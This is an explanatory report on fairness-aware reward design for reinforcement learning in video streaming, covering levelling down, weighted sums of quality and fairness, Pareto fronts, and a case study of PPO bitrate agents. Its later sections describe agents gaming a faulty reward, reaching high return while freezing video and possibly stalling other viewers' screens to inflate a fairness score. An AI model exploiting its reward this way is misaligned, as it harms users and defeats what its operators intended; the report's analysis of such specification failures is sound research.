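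The advertising simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) isolate the cause better. In some market conditions, the cheapest way for a platform to satisfy a fairness rule was to show important advertisements to fewer people in the better-served group, which helped nobody. The platform no longer did this when it also had to keep the total number of views unchanged.

### How often fairness methods level down

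The same problem occurs in programs that classify people, such as those that predict who will repay a loan. Designers often try to make such a program's error rates similar for different groups. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many methods achieve this by making the program worse for some or all groups. For example, if a cancer screening program misses more cancers in one group than in another, a designer can close the gap by making it miss more in the better-served group. This is often the easiest solution, because a designer can lower accuracy at will, but raising it for the worse-served group may take better data.

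Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured the effect on four prediction tasks based on US census data. One common method sets a separate decision threshold for each group so that their error rates match. It lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both for the whole population and for the worst-served subgroup. The other methods Tomar tested did not have this effect. The effect was also easy to detect, since overall accuracy stayed within one point of the original program's in only 1.7 percent of the cases where the threshold method narrowed a gap.

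Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, applied eight methods to 44 tasks that use tables of personal data, such as predicting income or credit risk. The disadvantaged groups generally gained and the advantaged groups lost, so the methods mostly moved benefits between groups rather than destroying them. Chen and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies of image and language programs, in which the disadvantaged groups did not gain. Levelling down is therefore common but not inevitable, and it seems to depend on the task and the method.

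Blandin and Kash give a reinforcement learning example, a small simulation of repeated lending in which a lender had to maximise profit while keeping the average credit scores of qualified applicants from two groups close together. In one scenario, the lender met the requirement by making poor decisions about the advantaged group until that group's credit scores fell. The disadvantaged group also ended up worse off than under a lender that pursued only profit.

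### Parfit's objection and two separate scores

In the 1990s the philosopher Derek Parfit used levelling down as an objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself. If that view is right, removing inequality is an improvement in at least one respect, however it happens. It would then be in one respect better if all sighted people went blind, although this would help no blind person, and many people find that conclusion absurd.

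Egalitarians such as Larry Temkin accept that universal blindness would be better in one respect, because it would make people more equal, but they think it would be far worse overall because equality is only one of several things that matter. Prioritarians avoid this conclusion by giving extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, without valuing equality in itself.

Temkin's reply defends F well. Hoßfeld and colleagues take much the same position when they write that a fairer system is not necessarily better. They claim only that a service with an F of 1 treats its users alike, not that it is good. Temkin's reply does not defend a weighted sum that favours levelling down, because the sum is supposed to be the overall judgement. When U rises from 0.377 to 0.380 in the example with four viewers, the sum ranks the second outcome as better overall, not just in one respect.

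Hoßfeld and colleagues advise operators to keep QoE and fairness as separate measures rather than merge them into a single utility function, so that operators can see the trade-off and decide how much fairness matters in a particular situation. They think fairness should most likely come second to overall QoE. One way to do this is to find the highest average QoE first and then choose the fairest of the solutions that reach it. In the example with four viewers, an operator following this rule could not lower the first viewer's score to 0.9, because the average would fall.

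Yet the same paper also illustrates a weighted sum, (1 − α)QoE + αF, where α is the weight of fairness. Hoßfeld and colleagues use it to compare five streaming algorithms. One of them, FINEAS, has both the highest average QoE and the highest F, so it has the highest sum at any weight. MSS has a higher QoE than FESTIVE but a lower F, and FESTIVE overtakes it once fairness has about half of the weight. Here the sum is only used to rank existing algorithms, and an operator can still look at both scores before accepting the result. An agent trained on the sum instead searches for any behaviour that raises it, which can include levelling down.

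## What a single coefficient can and cannot express

The coefficient α in αQoE + (1 − α)F sets an exchange rate between quality and fairness. At α = 0.25, lowering average quality by 0.03 while raising F by 0.01 leaves the reward unchanged. The rate is the same whether quality falls from 0.95 to 0.92 or from 0.03 to 0.

People rarely trade at a constant rate. Someone might swap a loaf of bread for a cinema ticket when they have plenty of food, but probably not when it is their last loaf. Similarly, a viewer with an excellent picture might accept a slightly softer one so that the neighbours can watch too, but a viewer whose video barely plays has little quality to give up.

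Suppose that two viewers have scores of 1.0 and 0.6. Their average is 0.8 and F is 0.6, so at α = 0.25 the reward is

0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.65

If both screens freeze and both scores fall to 0, F is 1 and the reward is 0.75. The weighted sum therefore ranks two frozen screens above one excellent picture and one decent one, and it's hard to imagine a viewer or operator agreeing. With two viewers and this α, freezing both screens earns a higher reward than any pair of scores whose gap is more than a third of their average. At α = 0.5, it still earns more than scores of 1.0 and 0.3.

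Weil and colleagues based their value of α on a calculation rather than on data from viewers. They imagined a phone, two televisions and a device showing three-dimensional video sharing a link of constant speed, and calculated the best bitrates for different values of α. As α rose, the best bitrates changed more often with the speed of the link, and the gaps between the devices widened. They chose 0.25 for most of their experiments so that each player's own quality would not overshadow fairness. The calculation included only bitrates that fitted within the link, so no screen froze. The resulting three-to-one trade-off between quality and fairness may be reasonable when every video is playing, but the reward they used in training also applied it when videos froze.

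### A compromise that no coefficient selects

A constant exchange rate can also rule out a good compromise at every value of α. Suppose ten people share a link and an operator can choose among three policies.

| Policy | Viewers' scores | Average quality | F | Reward at α = 0.25 | Reward at α = 0.5 | Reward at α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nine at 1, one at 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.525 | 0.65 | 0.775 |
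| B | Five at 0.8, five at 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | Five at 0.45, five at 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.775 | 0.65 | 0.525 |

Many operators would choose B. Policy A leaves one viewer with nothing, and C gives all ten viewers a worse picture than B does. B is also Pareto-optimal, since A is less fair and C has lower quality. But B does not have the highest reward at any value of α. Its reward is always 0.6, because its quality and fairness are both 0.6. A's reward is 0.4 + 0.5α and C's is 0.9 − 0.5α, and the larger of the two is always at least 0.65.

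An operator who starts with C and finds the picture too poor might raise α gradually. C remains the best policy until α reaches 0.5, when A replaces it. Average quality then rises from 0.4 to 0.9, but one viewer loses the picture altogether. Near α = 0.5, a small training error can decide which policy viewers get. At α = 0.51, for example, an agent that settles on C by mistake earns only 0.01 less reward than it would with A.

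A graph shows why B never earns the highest reward. If quality runs along one axis and fairness along the other, all the points that earn the same reward lie on a straight line, and α sets its slope. The best policy is the last available point the line touches as it slides outwards. The Pareto-optimal policies form the *Pareto front*, and B lies in a concave region, where the front bends inwards. Whatever its slope, the line passes the points in that region before it reaches a point on one side or the other.

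Researchers have known about this problem since at least 2008, when Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues argued in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* that combining several objectives into one number fundamentally limits which Pareto-optimal policies an agent can find. Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé point out in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that designers usually don't know the shape of the Pareto front beforehand, so they cannot tell whether a weighted sum is making the agent miss good policies.

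A standard test is Deep Sea Treasure, a small game in which a submarine looks for one of ten treasures. The more distant treasures are worth more but take longer to reach. The shortest route to each treasure is Pareto-optimal, and the front in the usual version is concave throughout. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, trained agents on this game with eleven weightings of treasure against time, and repeated the experiment ten times. The eleven weightings produced only two of the ten solutions, the nearest treasure and the farthest. In a second game, with three objectives, 64 weightings produced 14 solutions. Nobody knows the true front of that game, so poor training may explain some of the missing solutions.

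Weil and colleagues found similar jumps in streaming when they calculated the best bitrates for 100 values of α at each of 100 link speeds. Quality and fairness stayed the same over whole blocks of this grid and then changed abruptly. Each player can choose from only seven bitrates, so there are gaps between the possible outcomes.

Other ways of combining the scores can select B. Van Moffaert and colleagues proposed comparing each policy with an ideal point and using only the score that falls furthest short of it. If the ideal is 1 for both quality and fairness and the two have equal weight, the largest shortfall is 0.6 for A and C and 0.4 for B, so this method selects B. An operator could also choose the policy with the highest quality among those with an F of at least 0.6, which is again B. Neither method is certain to find every good policy in practice. In Shah and Jeewa's tests, the ideal-point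 method found three of the ten treasures, while a method that learns many policies at once found nine.

### Whether a lottery fills the gap

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the weighted sum does not cause the missing policies. They prove that if an agent can choose its actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the situation, the set of average results it can achieve is *convex*. Every point on the straight line between two achievable results is then also achievable, so the front has no dents.

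For the ten viewers, the simplest way to use chance is to toss a coin before each session and follow A or C accordingly. Quality and fairness then both average 0.65, compared with 0.6 for B. Once the operator allows lotteries, B is therefore no longer Pareto-optimal, and the weighted sum correctly excludes it. Lu and colleagues prove a stronger result, in which the agent follows one fixed rule throughout and randomises individual actions rather than tossing a coin at the start.

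Their result is compatible with the older one. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, state the limit for *deterministic* policies, which always take the same action in the same situation. According to *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024), the achievable averages form a shape with flat sides, with a deterministic policy at each corner. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one of two reasons to use a weighted sum, since each point on the Pareto front is then optimal for some set of weights. The other reason is that a designer can combine the scores before training and use any standard algorithm.

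A lottery between policies A and C can match a point between them, but no value of α makes an agent prefer that lottery to all others. At α = 0.5, A, C and every lottery between them earn 0.65, so an agent maximizing the sum has no reason to prefer an even lottery to one that picks A 99 times in 100. The best policy is C alone at α = 0.49 and A alone at α = 0.51. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that almost all weights lead to a corner, that a tiny error in the weights is enough to miss the flat side between two corners, and that an agent that does reach the flat side ends up at an arbitrary point on it.

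Lu and colleagues add a small bonus for acting unpredictably. The bonus rounds off the flat sides, so that each set of weights has one best result and a small change in the weights moves that result only slightly. On four simulated robots, agents trained this way did better than those trained with two earlier methods. But the bonus also changes the agent's objective, and performance dropped when they made it too large for one of the robots. In a video player, unpredictable actions would cause unpredictable changes in picture quality, which viewers dislike.

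The proof also assumes a single decision-maker who can see the full state of the environment. The players that Weil and colleagues trained act separately and have no information about each other. A lottery between A and C would require all ten players to see the same coin toss. If each tossed its own coin, some would follow A while others followed C, which could overload a link.

Even with a shared coin, the lottery never produces a session like B's. On some evenings nine people have a perfect picture and one has none, and on the others everyone has a poor picture. The lottery therefore never gives an operator quality and fairness of at least 0.5 on the same evening, which B does every time.

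Ding and colleagues describe two aims that differ on exactly this point. A commuter who drives to work every day cares about the average journey and can accept a rare bad one. A patient choosing a treatment cares about the balance of cure and side effects in one particular case, and good results for other patients are no compensation. A weighted sum cannot tell the two aims apart, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

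average of [αQoE + (1 − α)F] = α × (average QoE) + (1 − α) × (average F)

It gives the lottery the same reward as a policy that delivers 0.65 and 0.65 every evening.

Viewers may sometimes be more like the commuter. If the same ten people share the link all year and chance decides who gets what each evening, each of them averages 0.65 under the lottery, compared with 0.6 under B, but gets no picture at all one evening in twenty. If A always shuts out the same person, perhaps because of a weak connection at the far end of the house, that person gets no picture on half of all evenings.

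### Fair at each moment or fair over time

When viewers take turns, the period that F covers can change how the weighted sum ranks policies. Suppose two viewers alternate between scores of 0 and 1, so that one always has a perfect picture while the other has none. F is 0 at each step, but both viewers average 0.5 over time, so F calculated from these averages is 1. At α = 0.25, the reward is 0.125 by the step-by-step calculation and 0.875 by the long-run one. Two permanently frozen screens earn 0.75 either way, so they rank above taking turns when F is calculated at each step and below it when F is calculated from long-run averages.

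This happens because F is not linear in the viewers' scores, so the fairness computed from their average scores can differ from the average fairness across steps. Averaging over time can cancel gaps between viewers but never enlarge them, so F computed from the average scores is at least as high as the average of F at each step.

Reinforcement learning normally adds up a reward for each step, but Agarwal and Aggarwal (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Joint Optimization of Multiple Rewards*, show that no such sum can represent long-run fairness. If one user has received everything up to the last step, the fair decision is to give the last share to the other, but an agent that sees only the present cannot know this. They also describe a scheduler that always faces the same situation and has to serve one of two users. A deterministic policy that looks only at this situation serves the same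 user forever. Tossing a coin each time or remembering whose turn it is would be fair in the long run.

Agents can still learn curved objectives, but earlier methods needed far more trial and error than ordinary reinforcement learning. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of estimating, from a few samples, how changing the policy would affect the objective. With its method, halving the permitted error takes about four times as many samples, the same increase as for an ordinary reward.

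Equal totals can also hide unfairness. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) compare two plans for sending 80,000 doses of vaccine to two countries in four monthly deliveries. In the first plan, each country receives 10,000 doses a month. In the second, one country receives all its 40,000 doses in the first two months, and the other receives its doses in the last two. Both countries end up with the same total under either plan, but under the second, people in the country that waits go unprotected for longer. The researchers therefore distinguish *long-term* fairness, checked only at the end, from *periodic* fairness, checked at regular intervals, and *anytime* fairness, checked at every step.

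For video, the right interval depends on what viewers would tolerate. Two housemates might be happy to get the better picture on alternate evenings. If they swapped every four seconds between a perfect picture and a frozen one, their long-run averages would be just as equal, but neither could follow the film.

### What a moving average repairs

Weil and colleagues use a compromise. They calculate F from a moving average of each viewer's scores, in which recent segments count most:

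new average = κ × old average + (1 − κ) × latest score

The smoothing factor κ is between 0 and 1. When κ is 0, only the latest segment counts, and as κ approaches 1, the memory extends over the whole session. A correction makes the average start at the viewer's first score instead of 0. The table shows F once two viewers have been swapping scores of 0 and 1 after every segment for a while. The last column assumes four-second segments.

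| κ | F while the viewers take turns | Time for a score to lose 90 percent of its weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 seconds |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 16 seconds |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | About a minute and a half |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | About 15 minutes |

The moving average makes short turns count as nearly fair. It also lets a designer give a reward at every step again, because the running averages contain all the information about the past needed to compute F.

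Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, explain why a fading memory can be better than no memory or a perfect one. In their example without memory, Alice and Bob share a cake and a doughnut in every round. Both value the doughnut at 0.5, but the cake is worth 0.2 to Alice and 0.3 to Bob. A rule that protects the worse-off person in each round always gives Alice the doughnut, because Bob gets more from the cake than Alice would. After ten rounds, Alice has 5 points and Bob has 3.

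Perfect memory of everyone's totals would correct this, but it can overcorrect. If Alice has been alone for ten rounds before Bob arrives, the rule gives Bob priority until he has caught up, although Alice took nothing from him. Perfect memory also makes learning hard, because the totals keep growing and the agent keeps encountering values it never saw in training. A fading sum limits the total by multiplying it by a fixed factor below 1 before adding each new score. With a factor of 0.9, the total never exceeds ten times the highest single-round score. In Kumar and Yeoh's experiments, agents with fading memories learned fair policies, while those with perfect memories failed as the task grew longer.

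The moving average also discounts old events. At κ = 0.9, a freeze from two minutes ago has almost no effect on F, even if it made the viewer miss the end of a football match. If housemates take turns by the evening, F still stays low for nearly the whole evening, because the average covers far less time than a turn. A moving average also doesn't make F depend on how good the service is.

In the environment that Weil and colleagues built, each player observes its own moving average but not the other players' averages or F. A player with an average of 0.6 therefore cannot tell whether it should give way to viewers at 0.3 or try to catch up with viewers at 0.9. It can only learn which actions usually lead to high reward when its own average is 0.6.

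### Nominal and effective weight

At α = 0.25, fairness has three times the weight of quality, but this ratio can mislead because each score's influence also depends on how much it varies between the available policies. Suppose that F ranges only from 0.85 to 0.90 across these policies, while quality ranges from 0.2 to 0.9. The choice of policy can then change the fairness part of the reward by at most 0.75 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04, and the quality part by up to 0.25 × 0.7 ≈ 0.18. Quality therefore largely determines which policy earns the highest reward, despite its smaller weight.

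The influence of each score can therefore change with link speed even if α stays the same. On a very fast link, every sensible policy gives all viewers a score close to 1, so neither quality nor fairness varies much. On a slow link, both may vary widely, so a designer who tests α on one kind of link learns little about its effect on the other.

Putting both scores on a scale from 0 to 1 does not solve this. *DQ-Ladder* (Farahani, Azimi and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to decide which versions of a video a streaming service should store. The reward adds points for picture quality and subtracts points for decoding time (how long a device needs to unpack the video) and for changes in resolution. The paper rescaled quality and decoding time so that the lowest value of each became 0 and the highest became 1, then measured their *skewness*, which is 0 for a symmetrical set of values and positive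 when most values are low and a few are very high. Decoding time had a skewness of 2.4, while the two picture-quality metrics were much closer to 0, at 0.49 for XPSNR and −0.42 for VMAF.

Most decoding times were therefore near the bottom of the scale, which a few extreme cases stretched. The difference in decoding time between two typical versions hardly affects the reward, but in the extreme cases it can outweigh everything else. Farahani and colleagues concluded that equal weights could not balance the terms. However, skewness alone doesn't show how large the imbalance is, because that depends on the differences between the versions the agent can choose from.

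They responded by no longer requiring the three weights to add up to 1 and by tuning each one separately. This makes tuning more convenient but adds no new trade-offs. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because multiplying all three by the same positive number multiplies every policy's return by that number and leaves the ranking unchanged.

Farahani and colleagues chose the ratios by training agents with different weights and comparing the results with a fixed set of versions that Apple recommends. With all the weight on quality, the picture improved by about 1 decibel on XPSNR, but decoding took 14.4 seconds longer. With all the weight on decoding time, decoding took 2.1 seconds less, but the picture lost about 2 decibels. Weights of 0.8 for quality, 0.6 for decoding time and 0.1 for steady resolution shortened decoding by 0.72 seconds without making the picture worse, and they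 judged this the best balance. When they measured quality with VMAF instead, they settled on 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1. The ratio of quality to decoding time changed from 4:3 to 1:1, although the goal was still a good picture that devices could decode quickly.

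## A trained policy that scored well and stalled

The examples so far have mostly used invented scores. Weil and colleagues trained agents in a simulated household, using αQoE + (1 − α)F as the reward. At α = 0.25, the trained agents earned more reward than a simple hand-written rule, but the video froze for far longer.

Weil and colleagues posted the study on 28 October 2024, and its public record lists no later version. Their published code has two commits and no releases. The figures therefore come from one round of experiments with 2024 training methods.

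### Four screens and 50,000 connections

The household has the four devices that Weil and colleagues used to choose α: a phone, an HD television, a 4K television and a 3D video device. The 3D video needs more than 7.5 megabits per second to look about as good as the phone does at 0.5. All four can share a 2.75 megabit-per-second link at their lowest settings, but they need 82.68 megabits per second at their highest.

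The speed of the link follows recordings from the Federal Communications Commission, which measures American home connections by loading popular web pages. Weil and colleagues cut the recordings into traces of 200 seconds, tripled the speeds to suit four players, and dropped traces that averaged less than 3 megabits per second. Most of the remaining 176,873 traces were fairly steady, and speeds around 25 megabits per second were the most common. Agents trained on them would have had little practice with difficult links, so the researchers drew 10,000 traces from each of five classes:

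| Class | Average speed (megabits per second) | Variation in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 to 10 | Steady |
| Normal | 10 to 25 | Steady |
| High | 25 to 50 | Steady |
| Very high | Above 50 | Steady |
| Fluctuating | Above 3 | Standard deviation at least 35% of the average |

Training used 90 percent of the 50,000 traces, with 5 percent kept for checking progress and 5 percent for the final test. Because the classes have equal weight, the test averages reflect a much harder mix of connections than the original recordings contained.

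In the main experiments, the link divides its capacity in proportion to the bitrates the players request. Suppose four players request 1, 2, 3 and 4 megabits per second on a link that carries 5. The requests total 10, so each player receives half of what it requested and takes two seconds to download one second of video. A single player that requests too much therefore slows all four downloads equally, and the four buffers tend to empty at the same time.

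Each player observes its own buffer level, download times and average QoE, but nothing about the other players. Its reward for each segment is 0.25 QoE + 0.75F. *Spectral Graph Analysis for Predicting QoE Fairness Sensitivity in Wireless Communication Networks* (Jian, Ren and Cheng, 2026) describes an earlier system with a similar reward, the sum of average QoE, changes in QoE and a fairness index.

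Weil and colleagues meant to penalize stalls heavily. They set the decay rate λ in the exponential QoE formula to 10, so a 0.1-second stall removes 63 percent of a segment's score and a half-second stall removes more than 99 percent.

### How the agents learned

The agents learned by *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). A neural network receives a player's observations and assigns a probability to each of the seven bitrates. The player streams a batch of videos, choosing bitrates at random according to these probabilities. A second network, the *critic*, estimates the reward that usually follows each situation. Training then makes a choice more probable if it led to more reward than the critic estimated, and less probable if it led to less.

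PPO limits how far one batch can change the policy. In Luo and colleagues' streaming system, which also uses PPO, training multiplies the surplus reward by the ratio of the choice's new probability to its old one, but gives no further credit once the ratio leaves the range 0.8 to 1.2. If a successful choice had a probability of 0.30, raising it beyond 0.36 in that round earns no further credit. The limit prevents one lucky batch from ruining a policy. But an agent that improves in small steps can also get stuck on a policy that no small step improves, even if a very different policy would earn more.

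Weil and colleagues gave each of the four players its own network. The networks received the last eight observations and actions and trained on batches of 4,000 samples for up to 1,000 rounds.

For comparison, the researchers tested three simple players: one always chose the lowest bitrate, one always chose the highest, and one chose at random. They also wrote a rule called Greedy-8, which starts at the lowest bitrate. It then averages the download speeds of up to eight previous segments and picks the highest bitrate that that average speed would support without a stall. The rule does not use α or F.

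Proportional sharing can keep greedy players' speeds unequal. If two of them request 1 and 3 megabits per second on a link that carries 8, they receive 2 and 6. If each then requests the speed it just measured, the split stays at three to one. Weil and colleagues therefore also tested the players with Minerva, a different way of dividing the link.

In *End-to-End Transport for Video QoE Fairness*, Nathan, Sivaraman and colleagues (2019) designed Minerva for real networks, where players do not know about each other. At short intervals, Minerva measures a player's download rate, estimates the quality that rate allows, and gives the player a weight equal to the rate divided by the quality. The players then share the link's capacity in proportion to their weights. Suppose a phone and a television each receive 4 megabits per second, and the phone's quality is 0.9 while the television's is 0.6.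 Their weights are 4/0.9 = 4.4 and 4/0.6 = 6.7, so in the next round the phone receives 3.2 megabits per second and the television 4.8. As this repeats, their qualities converge.

Minerva applies max-min fairness to QoE instead of bitrate, and it keeps the link fully used. In one test by Nathan and colleagues, where videos started and stopped at different times, it reduced stalling by 47 percent on average. Weil and colleagues used a simpler version, where the simulator directly calculates the bandwidth shares that would give all players the same quality.

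### A high return with long stalls

The table gives the test averages over all players and link classes. The results for PPO are from the best of three training runs.

| Player | Link sharing | Return | QoE | Fairness F | Stall per segment (seconds) | Video finished (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest bitrate | Proportional | 55.15 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 100.0 |
| Highest bitrate | Proportional | 44.87 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 4.69 | 56.4 |
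| Random | Proportional | 67.07 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 85.6 |
| Greedy-8 | Proportional | 85.15 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 100.0 |
| PPO | Proportional | 88.93 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 99.6 |
| Greedy-8 | Minerva | 89.32 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 100.0 |
| PPO | Minerva | 81.73 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 98.7 |

The returns imply that each session consists of 100 one-second segments, so the highest possible return is 100. A stall of 0.21 seconds per segment adds up to about 21 seconds of freezing in 100 seconds of video. The PPO players hardly stalled in the high and very high classes, so they must have averaged about 0.35 seconds of stalling per segment in the other three, or 35 seconds per session.

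The video looked good while it was playing, with an average picture quality of 0.90 under PPO and 0.86 under Greedy-8. Stalls account for nearly all of the drop from 0.90 to PPO's QoE of 0.69, a loss equivalent to about one segment in four scoring zero.

Weil and colleagues call the trained agent "unusable in practice", although no viewers rated its sessions. The curve that Hoßfeld and colleagues fitted to viewers' ratings supports this judgement. It gives a session with 21 seconds of stalling at most 1.6 out of 5, even if all the stalling comes in a single stall. A session with one one-second stall, which is roughly Greedy-8's average, scores 4.0.

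The weighted sum nevertheless ranks PPO above Greedy-8 when both use proportional sharing. PPO's QoE is 0.16 lower, which costs it 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04 per segment, but its fairness is 0.11 higher, which earns it 0.75 × 0.11 ≈ 0.08. (The paper's abstract says that a simple greedy heuristic outperforms PPO, but on return this is only true of the version with Minerva.)

If both policies stay as they are and only α changes, the average reward per segment is

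PPO: 0.69α + 0.96(1 − α) = 0.96 − 0.27α

Greedy-8: 0.85α + 0.85(1 − α) = 0.85

PPO gets a higher reward than Greedy-8 only when α is below 0.11/0.27, or about 0.41. An operator who weighted quality and fairness equally would therefore prefer Greedy-8. This threshold is approximate because it is calculated from rounded averages, and it can't be used to predict what agents trained at another α would do.

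### Why frozen screens score well

Weil and colleagues suggest that the agents sometimes accept stalls because the low QoE caused by stalling leads to high fairness. They cite the player that always picks the highest bitrate. On most links its downloads take far too long, all four screens freeze, and everyone's QoE falls to nearly the same level. Its average QoE is 0.11, but its fairness rounds to 1.00.

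This player has a poor return, which might seem to show that the reward punishes freezing. But per segment it earns

0.25 × 0.11 + 0.75 × 1.00 ≈ 0.78

The player that always picks the lowest bitrate almost never stalls, but its reward is only 0.55 per segment. Its fairness is also 0.55, because picture quality differs so much between the four devices.

The highest-bitrate player has a low return because it finishes fewer segments. Each trace allows 200 seconds to download 100 seconds of video, and this player downloads only 56 seconds on average. Multiplying 56.4 segments by its average reward of 0.78 per segment gives about 44, close to the reported 44.87. If it had earned the same average reward over all 100 segments, its return would have been about 78, well above the returns of the random and lowest-bitrate players.

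The time limit therefore discourages very long stalls but not shorter ones. Suppose all four screens froze for half a second before every segment. Each segment would earn about 0.75, like the two frozen screens in the last section. The session would take about 150 seconds, within the limit, and return about 75, compared with 55 for smooth playback at the lowest bitrates. A link of 3 megabits per second has almost no room for higher bitrates, so the reward there favours an unwatchable session over the best uninterrupted one the link can carry.

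This is a specification failure, and it fits the results. PPO combined high fairness with low QoE and stalled mainly on slow or unsteady links. But this does not prove that the fairness term caused the stalls. The agents might instead have misjudged the link, and proportional sharing would still have made everyone stall together and kept F high.

### Training with more weight on quality

Weil and colleagues also trained PPO agents at α = 0.5 and α = 0.75, which give the fairness term less weight. These agents stalled less, as would be expected if the fairness term caused the stalls. Average QoE tended to rise and fairness to fall. But the agents still stalled during playback in the low, normal and fluctuating classes, and none of the three values of α was clearly better than the others on both scores.

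The delay before the video started also grew. Weil and colleagues presume that the agents chose a higher bitrate for the first segment to avoid the penalty for switching quality later. This penalty seems too small to explain much. Its coefficient δ is 0.025, so a player that climbs from the worst quality to the best loses at most 0.024 points of QoE in total. At a quality of 0.9, a start-up delay of 0.03 seconds lowers QoE by more than that.

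A likelier explanation is the score of the first segment itself. The decay rate is 1 for start-up delay, compared with 10 for stalls during playback. A first segment with a quality of 0.9 that arrives after one second scores 0.33, while one with a quality of 0.2 that arrives immediately scores 0.2. Either way, the agents found a second weakness in the formula, which penalises waiting much less before the video starts than during playback.

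The remaining stalls are harder to explain. With four players, levelling one down raises the reward only if that player's score is more than 2α/(1 − α) standard deviations above the mean, and no score can be more than 1.73 standard deviations above the mean.

| α | Standard deviations above the mean needed | Possible with four players? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 2 | No |
| 0.75 | 6 | No |

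The stalls in the runs at 0.5 and 0.75 therefore need another explanation. This calculation is original to this report, and it ignores buffers, moving averages and the effect of one choice on later ones.

One possible cause is that a player can also lower everybody's QoE. With proportional sharing, it can do this just by requesting a bitrate that the link cannot carry. Suppose that α is 0.5 and all four players are at their lowest bitrates, where F is 0.55. A player whose own QoE is y then receives a reward of 0.5y + 0.275. If it makes all four screens freeze, every QoE score falls to almost 0, F rises to almost 1, and its reward becomes about 0.5. It therefore gains whenever y is below 0.45. At least one player has this incentive, because four scores with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.225 must include one of 0.42 or less. At α = 0.75, a player gains only if its QoE is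 below 0.15.

The reward encourages this because each player's QoE term covers only its own viewer. The player that freezes the other three screens loses very little of its own quality and receives the whole increase in F. Freezing would lower the four players' average reward from 0.55 to 0.5, so a team that shared its rewards would not choose it at this α. Nobody has checked whether the agents learned to do this. The three-dimensional player is the obvious candidate, since its quality is low at low bitrates, and Weil and colleagues report that its bitrate choices varied much more than those of the other PPO players at α = 0.25.

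Weil and colleagues do not report a run at α = 1. Such a run would have helped to separate these explanations, because any remaining stalls could not have been a way of raising F.

### How much was due to poor training

The reward can favour stalls, but the agents also missed better policies. Greedy-8 with Minerva has a return of 89.32, slightly higher than the best PPO run's 88.93, with about a tenth of the stalling. The comparison is not quite fair to PPO, because Minerva shares the link differently and PPO's players could not have learned to switch to it.

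In the like-for-like comparison, where both sets of players used Minerva, PPO's return was 7.6 points below Greedy-8's. PPO also had lower QoE, lower fairness and about twenty times as much stalling. The reward's trade-off between QoE and fairness cannot explain this result, since Greedy-8 scored higher on both. Weil and colleagues suspect that Minerva makes learning harder because, unlike with proportional sharing, the players do not finish their downloads at the same time.

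Greedy-8 could also have been a stronger baseline. Weil and colleagues averaged eight segments as a compromise between reacting too quickly and too slowly. On the traces they used to check progress, the Minerva version got a higher return when it averaged four segments, and the version with proportional sharing got a higher return when it averaged more than eight.

The three PPO runs also reached different returns, although they used the same reward. The best run had a considerably higher return than the other two, mainly because it did better on the fluctuating links. In the two weaker runs, the return on the hardest of these links rose and then fell during training, so those agents were moving away from a policy that earned more of the reward they were trained on. Reporting only the best run is reasonable if the aim is to find out what PPO can achieve, but someone who trained an agent only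 once would probably get a worse result than the table shows.

In one recorded session, the PPO players' behavior looks more like poor judgement than a preference for equality. The link slows after about 60 seconds. The greedy players with Minerva react quickly and finish downloading 100 seconds of video in less than 100 seconds, with very little stalling. The PPO players lower their bitrates about ten seconds later, but raise them again whenever the speed briefly recovers, and they take more than 120 seconds to finish. Across all the tests with proportional sharing, PPO's buffers held an average of 4.2 seconds of video, compared with 7.0 for Greedy-8. A player in this environment cannot cancel a download once it has started, so a high bitrate chosen during a brief recovery can use up most of a small buffer.

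Stalling also fell considerably during training on the three difficult classes of links, then levelled off above zero. This rules out agents that started with smooth playback and learned to stall. It does not show why the agents stopped improving, because an agent would level off in the same way whether it had reached the best policy under a faulty reward or was stuck on a poor policy.

Other experiments suggest that training on a wide range of connections is difficult even without a fairness term. Luo and colleagues trained several systems with the linear QoE formula on many kinds of network recordings. On recordings from one set of 4G links, Pensieve scored 1,161, while RobustMPC, a planner that does not learn, scored 1,283. Their own system, SABR, scored 1,310. SABR first learns to imitate a planner that searches five segments ahead, then improves through PPO. Across all eight sets of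 test recordings, it had the best average rank in both benchmarks that Luo and colleagues built. The results show that a learned policy can fall well short of what its reward allows, but they do not show how much of SABR's gain came from imitation, because Luo and colleagues did not test PPO without the imitation stage.

PPO can work well with groups of agents. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reports strong results with little tuning in four families of games, including StarCraft and the card game Hanabi. It also finds that performance depends on implementation details. Weil and colleagues tried two variations, one in which the players shared a network and one with a different kind of memory, and neither beat their main version.

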